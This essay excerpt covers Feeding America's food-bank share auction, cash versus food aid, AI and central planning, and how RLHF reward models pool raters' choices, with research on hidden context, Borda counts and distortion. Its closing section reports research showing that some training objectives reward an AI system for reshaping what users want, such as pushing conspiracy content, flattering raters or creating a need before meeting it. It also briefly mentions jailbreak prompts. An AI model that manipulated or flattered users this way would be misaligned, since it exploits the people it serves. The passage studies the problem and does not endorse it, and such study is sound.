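- Each food bank gets shares in proportion to its Goal Factor, and can spend them only on food and other donated goods.
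- There are two auctions every weekday. Food banks submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder gets the load and pays its bid.
- Each night, Feeding America returns the shares spent that day to all the food banks, again by Goal Factor. If they spent 10,000 shares in total, a food bank with 2% of the total need gets 200.
- Food banks can save shares, and can bid as low as −2,000, which means being paid in shares to take away a load that nobody wants.

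One of the designers, John Arnold, ran a food bank in Michigan and told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." He and other directors worried that markets favour the strong. The designers therefore let smaller food banks borrow shares without interest and allowed food banks to bid jointly for part of a truckload. They also chose sealed bids, so that nobody could gain by having staff watch the screen until the last minute. Arnold became one of the keenest users of the system.

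The bids revealed wants that nobody at Feeding America had guessed. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food banks already had so much produce from local donors that another pound was worth almost nothing to them, much like the last bucket of water in Jevons's theory. Prendergast points out that the low price doesn't mean they disliked vegetables.

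Food banks also wanted different things at different times. When Prendergast grouped them by their purchases over five years, those that bought less of the expensive food than average took 20% more of the cheap food than equal shares would have given them. When he regrouped them every two months, they took 94% more. Some of this increase reflects luck in the auctions, though he chose two-month periods rather than shorter ones to limit that. He concludes that much of the system's value comes from temporary rebalancing.

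In *Choice by Design*, Altmann studied this more closely using records of 26,617 auctions from 2014 to 2017. After a food bank won a load of one type of food, it was 35% less likely to bid for that type over the following days, and it resumed bidding as it gave the food out. Altmann could not observe the warehouses, but estimated that changes in their stocks explained 93% of the variation in bidding that other factors left unexplained. A full warehouse changes what a food bank wants, just as a large lunch changes what Ana wants. The auction adjusted to these changes without anyone having to report them, because a food bank with enough potatoes stopped bidding for them.

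Estimates of the total gain vary. Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, found that the change raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year, and that donations rose by more than 100 million pounds. In *Choice by Design*, Altmann estimates that the benefit was equivalent to 32.7% more food, up from 17.1% in an earlier version of the study, *Choice, Welfare, and Market Design* (2023). To add up the food banks' gains in the later version, Altmann assumes that a random part of a load's value varies equally at every food bank, and a different assumption would give a different total.

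Much of the gain may not have required prices. Altmann simulated systems between the queue and the auction, and attributed 16% of the improvement to offering each load to every food bank, 36% to letting them show how much they wanted it, and 48% to allocating the day's loads together rather than one after another. A food bank that can see everything on offer doesn't have to take juice in the morning for fear of getting nothing later. Feeding America could have published a daily list without holding an auction, but it would still have needed a way to choose between food banks that wanted the same load. Altmann could not simulate such a system.

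Small food banks received 72% more food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutritional quality, according to Prendergast's later study. The organisation set up a committee to hear complaints of unfairness, but by the end of 2011 no food bank had brought one. In Altmann's simulations, about 88% of food banks were better off than under the queue, and none was worse off by a statistically significant amount. Prendergast also says that the auction moved resources to the neediest parts of the country. His figures show that food banks he calls "food poor" gained, but the evidence for his claim is weaker than it sounds because he classifies food banks by what they bought, not by the poverty of their areas.

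The auction can't create food that nobody has donated. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) followed a Missouri food bank that wanted baby formula after a government shutdown had interrupted the usual supplies. Every other food bank wanted it too. The Missouri food bank won a truck of snacks for 3,000 shares, but the formula went to a food bank in New York for 40,000, more than Missouri's had in its account. The bids don't show whether New York's need was greater, because food banks receive shares according to the number of poor people they serve, so a large one can outbid a small one whose need is just as urgent.

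Feeding America made one central judgment for each food bank, the Goal Factor, without ranking every need of every client. It left the choice between cereal and potatoes to people who knew what was in the warehouse. Hayek's argument about knowledge explains why this worked better than the queue. His argument about values applies less here, because the food banks already shared the aim of feeding the poor and broadly accepted a measure of who was poor. Prendergast adds that the system suits organisations that deal with each other for years and get new supplies daily, so a food bank outbid today can wait for another truck. It would suit people with urgent needs less well, such as someone thirsty in a heat wave, who can't wait long.

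### Money or food

Aid agencies similarly choose whether to give poor households food or cash. If they give cash, officials don't have to find out whether Ana needs water or bread. Leight and Gentilini (2025), in *Cash, Food, and Vouchers*, reviewed two decades of studies and found few meaningful differences between cash and food in their effects on consumption, food security or assets. Cash is usually much cheaper to deliver. In Ecuador, it cost $2.99 to deliver a $40 cash transfer and $11.46 to deliver food of similar value, so $10,000 would pay for 232 cash transfers or 194 food transfers, including delivery.

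In Ecuador and Yemen, food did more to raise calorie intake. An agency that mainly wants to improve nutrition might therefore choose food, even if the recipients would prefer something else.

Most people in a large Ethiopian programme wanted at least part of their payment in food, especially when food prices were high, and some seem to have worried that they would spend cash unwisely. Households that lived near markets or had more secure supplies of food were more likely to prefer cash. A fixed sum of money buys less when prices rise, while a sack of grain still feeds as many people, so even money, a general-purpose good, is worth more in some circumstances than in others.

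Cash can also raise prices. *Cash transfers and inflation* (Allen and Gentilini, 2025) concludes that it has little effect on the prices of most goods but can cause inflation when it greatly increases demand for something whose supply can't easily grow. If a town has 300,000 bottles of water and 600,000 people who each need one, giving everyone another $5 will raise the price but still leave 300,000 people thirsty until more water arrives.

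Shapiro (2019), in *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness*, tested in Kenya whether aid works better when people get the kind they value more, as it should if they know their own needs best. Researchers asked about 3,000 people on low incomes how much cash would be as good for them as a particular farming programme, such as training, seeds and fertiliser, or 25 chicks. They then randomly gave each person either the programme or its cost in cash. People who received the option they had valued more did no better in consumption, food security, assets or psychological well-being than people who received the other. But those who got cash reported more autonomy, by 0.13 standard deviations, and were more likely to feel that the organisation trusted them.

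This is evidence against the simplest argument for letting people choose. It is weaker evidence about thirst and hunger, because the Kenyans had to predict an investment's results over several months, while Ana only has to notice that she is thirsty. The food banks were also choosing goods whose use they understood well. Choice seems likely to help most when people know something about their present state that the giver doesn't.

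### AI and the planner's missing knowledge

Some economists now ask whether artificial intelligence could give planners the knowledge that Hayek said they lacked. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that powerful AI favours central control because it can record local knowledge that people used to carry in their heads and can process far more information than a human manager. A shopkeeper may once have known better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think Walmart's sales data can give the executive the advantage.

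They illustrate the claim with a model in which either headquarters or the local managers can own a chain of cafés. If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, the business does better when they own the cafés, because ownership gives them more reason to learn what their neighbourhoods like. Once headquarters can hold this knowledge too, central ownership is sure to do better if coordinating the cafés multiplies the return on a manager's effort by a large enough factor. Suppose there are 100 cafés and a manager working alone could get 20% of the return available in partnership with headquarters. The factor then has to exceed about 12 if headquarters can keep track of only 10 cafés, but only about 1.2 if AI lets it keep track of all 100.

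Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list reasons why some decisions may stay local, including unusual tastes, delays in communication, laws that require human oversight, and people's wish to have humans decide certain things. They expect most of the technical obstacles to shrink. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of their work, Goldfarb says they are right to draw attention to the possibility of centralisation. Brynjolfsson regards centralisation as a danger as well as a gain in efficiency. In an email quoted in Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026), he called the risk of "extreme concentration — both economic and political" very real on the present path. A reader's comment on a Cosmos Institute essay distinguishes centralisation from complete central planning, since an economy could become far more centralised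 than today's without anyone planning all of it.

AI could plausibly solve much of the problem in the town that agrees to give water to the thirstiest. Systems that track the weather, people's movements and past purchases could predict who will be thirsty and where, and would handle a heat wave better than a fixed stock of bottles. But a planner can record only knowledge that somebody has already revealed. Feeding America learned how much more cereal was worth than produce because food banks had to give up one to get the other. A central system would have needed either those bids or an accurate account of every warehouse.

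The café chain also has an advantage over a government because its headquarters and managers all want a larger surplus and disagree only about how to divide it. That makes them more like Hayek's general than his economic planner. A system that knew everything about Ana and Ben could predict how each would vote on the clinic and the concert hall, but it would still need a rule for deciding which to build. A rule based on sales data would give the most weight to the people who spend the most, since Walmart's records include the peppermint ice cream that customers bought but not what others wanted and couldn't afford.

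## Fitting one objective to many people's choices in machine learning

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so companies that build AI chatbots ask many people to compare answers and train the chatbot on their choices. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, turns these choices into a single set of scores without recording what state each person was in.

### How a reward model works

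Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard procedure. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person, or rater, picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to fit a reward model, a program that gives each response a score r. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that response x beats response y depends only on the difference between their scores:

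P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 0.69 gives the higher-scoring response a 67% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Developers find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

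This procedure assumes that all the comparisons reflect a single score function. If two raters disagree, it treats the disagreement as random error, even if both accurately reported what they wanted. *Direct preference optimisation*, a popular alternative, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this method has the same problem.

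### When nobody records the rater's state

Suppose raters compare water with bread. Two thirds of them are hungry and one third are thirsty, with these utilities:

| | Hungry raters | Thirsty raters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Bread | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

If all the raters choose what they want, bread wins 67% of the comparisons and gets a score 0.69 higher than water's. A system trained on these scores will serve everyone bread, although water's average utility is five times bread's.

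The comparisons would be the same if water were worth only 1.5 to the thirsty raters. Its average utility would then be 0.5, and bread would be the better choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many there are. Taking these averages also requires assuming that we can compare utility between people.

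Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as a rater's state, identity or reading of the instructions. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the grant.

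They also worked out that, when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank options exactly by Borda count, which is an option's average chance of beating the other options. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed an equivalent voting rule in the eighteenth century, the points system Ana and Ben used to vote on water, bread and a blanket.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give any option any score. Halpern and colleagues explain the main step, which is that at the best fit, each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. If the prediction for bread were too low, for example, raising bread's score would improve the fit. An option with a higher score always has a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores rank the options in the same order as the actual average win rates.

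With two options, the Borda count follows the majority, but with more, the result can depend on which other options the raters see. Suppose hungry raters rank bread first, then water, then a blanket, while thirsty raters rank water first, then the blanket, then bread. The table shows average win rates if each pair comes up equally often.

| | Water and bread only | With one blanket | With two almost identical blankets |
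|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Bread | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Adding the second blanket puts water ahead of bread, although no rater has changed how they rank the two. Halpern and colleagues note that this effect matters for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. Raters can also gain by lying. If the hungry raters claimed to prefer the blankets to water, water's average would fall to 33% and bread would win.

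### Detecting hidden context

To detect the problem, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. One version gives each option a mean and a variance. They then calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the options. The rest comes from hidden context, so a low r² is a sign of the problem.

They tested this on a public set of comparisons in which some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness ones, but 0.53 when they combined the two without labels. The method can therefore detect a mixture of two aims even when the data don't identify them.

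The ranges also helped with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above a safe one for 25% of the jailbreak prompts. Another version of the new method cut this to 13% when the researchers judged each response by the low end of its range. This version was 66% accurate on ordinary questions about helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

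Detecting hidden context doesn't reveal which option has the higher average utility. For the water and bread comparisons, the mean-and-variance version would give an r² below 0.1, but it would still put bread's mean above water's. It also couldn't distinguish raters in two different states from raters who each choose bread at random two-thirds of the time.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

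Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss by a training method's distortion. This is the largest possible ratio of the highest average utility a system could achieve to the average it achieves after training. In their model, everyone's utilities lie on a common scale from 0 to 1. People sometimes choose the option they like less, especially when they like the two almost equally, and a number β controls how reliable their choices are. If β is 5, people choose the better option 99% of the time when it is worth 1 more to them, but only 62% of the time when it is worth 0.1 more.

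These less reliable choices contain information about how much people care. Dividing the utilities in the water and bread example by 10 makes water worth 1 to thirsty raters and bread worth 0.1 to hungry ones. With β at 5, the thirsty raters nearly always choose water, while the hungry ones choose bread only 62% of the time. Water then wins 58% of all comparisons, so pooling the choices gives the right answer. If the hungry raters always chose bread, bread would win most comparisons.

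Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, use this effect to defend the Borda count. When people choose with perfect consistency, its distortion has no upper limit. When they choose as in the Bradley–Terry model, its distortion is at most

β × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

or about 5.1 if β is 5. The system then achieves at least a fifth of the highest possible average utility. Gölz and colleagues had proved a weaker limit of about 6.4. They also showed that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below half of Alipour and Goyal's limit when there are many options, so even the best method guarantees only about two fifths of the highest average.

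The penalty for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour can make the loss much larger. Here is an invented case based on a construction by Gölz and colleagues, again with β at 5:

| | Utility to 97% of people | Utility to 3% of people | Average utility | Chance of beating the hot meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot meal | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | n/a |
| Bread | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| Water | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |

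If nearly all the comparisons involve the hot meal, water gets a slightly higher score than bread. A system that can hardly ever serve the meal, like a chatbot whose original behaviour almost never includes a certain kind of response, will then serve water instead of bread. This gives people less than a sixth of the average utility they could have had. Pooling favours a small minority in this case, so it doesn't always amount to majority rule. The example requires raters to compare a very different mix of responses from the one the chatbot usually produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when the two mixes match.

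They show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee even with the penalty. It trains the system so that no rival would win more than half of the comparisons against it. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the system varies its responses. But in the original water and bread example, where raters always choose what they want, it would still serve everyone bread, because bread wins 67% of the comparisons.

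Asking each person for more than one comparison can help. Halpern and colleagues explain that a single comparison per person can't distinguish a population in which nobody cares from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, because each option wins half the time in both. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people and how common each is. This works less well when people's states change, because Ana may be thirsty when she makes one comparison and hungry when she makes the other.

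High average utility can also hide large differences between groups. In the original example, serving everyone water produces the higher average utility but gives the hungry two thirds nothing. Brodkey and Tamez (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the Nash learning guarantee applies only to the whole population. They look for methods that give the same guarantee to several overlapping groups at once.

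### What a single score does well

Giving each response a single score takes less data than modeling each pair of responses separately. With 100 responses there are 4,950 pairs, and a model that treats them separately learns about each pair only from direct comparisons of those two responses. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) shows that a response's score can instead draw on all 99 pairs that include it. This assumes that a single score describes people's preferences correctly.

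A single score also preserves agreement. If raters in every state prefer one response to another, the preferred response must have the higher Borda count. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses this property to learn safe behaviour from people who want different things but all avoid the same dangers. For instance, hungry and thirsty raters would both rank a poisoned drink last. Halpern and colleagues caution that a reward model can lose this agreement when developers restrict it to a limited family of score functions.

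People also disagree about whether favouring broadly acceptable answers is a strength. Doing so keeps a small group with extreme preferences from dominating, but can rank bland answers above ones that some people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason some chatbots feel like "the safe average".

The case for a single objective depends partly on how stable people's wants are. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that training on one objective improves welfare if people will judge the system by that same objective when they use it. A chatbot that helps with arithmetic comes close to meeting this condition. If what matters to people varies from one occasion to the next, as it roughly does for a kitchen serving Ana, a system that keeps several kinds of response available can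 do better.

### Scores that depend on the person or the state

If the kitchen knew who was thirsty, it could give them water and everyone else bread. Average utility would be 4, compared with 3.33 for serving everyone water and 0.67 for serving everyone bread. *AllotNet* (2026) takes this approach to judgments about allocating humanitarian aid. It learns several sets of weights and combines them using recorded information about the context, so that it doesn't average different cultures' judgments into a rule that none of them holds. State-dependent weights can also help artificial agents. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a simulated agent survived better when its priorities varied with its circumstances.

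Other models adapt to the individual. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a model that infers a new person's score function from a few of their comparisons. The model would infer different score functions for Ana and Ben, but it would not distinguish Ana's preferences when she is thirsty from her preferences when she is hungry. If she made all her comparisons after a walk in the sun, the model would treat her as someone who always prefers water. Halpern and colleagues also mention the risk that personalised systems will reinforce people's existing views and narrow the information they see.

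Some relevant states are hard to record. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies raters who notice only part of what matters, and so choose differently than they would after considering everything. This resembles Dietrich and List's theory, in which a person's preferences depend on which properties are salient.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) drop Savage's assumption that a prize has the same utility in every state of nature. They consider an AI assistant that learns what a person wants by observing choices between acts, each of which specifies what will happen in every state. The assistant learns the utility of whole acts without dividing it into beliefs and utilities for outcomes. From what Ana packs, it could learn that she values "water whatever the weather" more than "bread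 whatever the weather".

This is enough to predict her choices, but it does not solve the identification problem. The description of each act must also include the relevant states, so the approach cannot recover a rater's thirst if nobody recorded it.

Benavoli and colleagues also object to making raters choose between options they cannot compare. Such raters may pick one option today and the other tomorrow, and the assistant will then treat them as irrational. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that an assistant should allow for incomparable options and track its uncertainty, so that it can leave decisions to the person when their preference is unclear.

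### Standards instead of preferences

A more basic criticism is that preferences are the wrong thing to aim at, even if developers could measure them perfectly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons as they need them, and that these preferences vary with context and over time. A utility function also cannot represent an incomplete ranking. For example, someone may be unable to decide between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom.

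They accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade off cost against quality or time against comfort. But they doubt that it can guide a general assistant that helps someone for years. They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, negotiated and agreed on by the people it affects. A general assistant should try to be a good assistant, which would mean admitting uncertainty about what a person wants, helping with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, leaving room for the person's values to develop, and refusing to harm others.

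They argue that existing training already does some of this. Raters usually judge which response is more helpful or honest, rather than which one they want. This should reduce the effect of a rater's own state, because a hungry rater can recognise that a lost walker needs water. But it won't remove the effect entirely, since the gym-goers who read about the lost hikers were also judging someone else's needs, and their answers depended on whether they had just exercised.

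Agreeing on standards may also be easier than agreeing on what to do in each case, but people will still disagree about what a good assistant does. Someone has to decide whose judgment counts, so this proposal still requires combining people's judgments, but about standards instead of individual cases. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) extends the criticism, tracing the use of preferences in AI training to the economic theory that choices reveal what people value.

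### Systems that change what people want

The methods above treat people's wants as something to discover, but an AI system may also change those wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who does not want a system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Bob rates seeing the first theory at −100, but once it has changed him, he rates seeing each further one at +100. Showing him three theories therefore totals +100, while showing him none totals 0.

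What the system should do depends on which of Bob's ratings count:

| What the system maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| The sum of Bob's ratings at the time | Shows him conspiracy theories if it can show at least three |
| Ratings by the person Bob is at the end | Shows them even if it can show only one |
| Ratings by the person Bob is at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps showing them if he already believes them |
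| Improvements that every possible Bob accepts | Leaves him alone |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find flaws in each. The last rule in the table resembles Bernheim and Rangel's requirement that all of a person's choices agree. It protects Bob, but in other cases it could prevent a system from helping someone in ways they would later appreciate. For example, the same numbers could describe a child who hates the first piano lesson and loves the rest. Adding Bob's beliefs to the description of each outcome doesn't help, because the system still needs a rule for choosing between the two versions of Bob.

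Carroll and colleagues argue that systems that recommend videos or posts often maximise something like the first objective, because they count clicks as they happen. Language model training is closer to the second, since raters judge a response after reading it, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may encourage flattery. Planning less far ahead can remove some reasons to influence people, but it can also encourage clickbait, which attracts attention at first but later loses people's trust. These examples show what an objective would reward, not how often real systems change people's wants.

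*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI. If so, measuring how well a system satisfies people's preferences can't show whether it respects what they want or has shaped their wants to suit itself.

Thirst is less open to this kind of manipulation, at least in Keramati and Gutkin's drive model. A system could make Ana thirsty with salty pretzels and then give her water. If it counted both changes in her drive, the harm from the salt would cancel the benefit of the water, and discounting the later benefit would leave a small net loss. But if it counted only how much she enjoyed the water, it would score higher by giving her the pretzels first.
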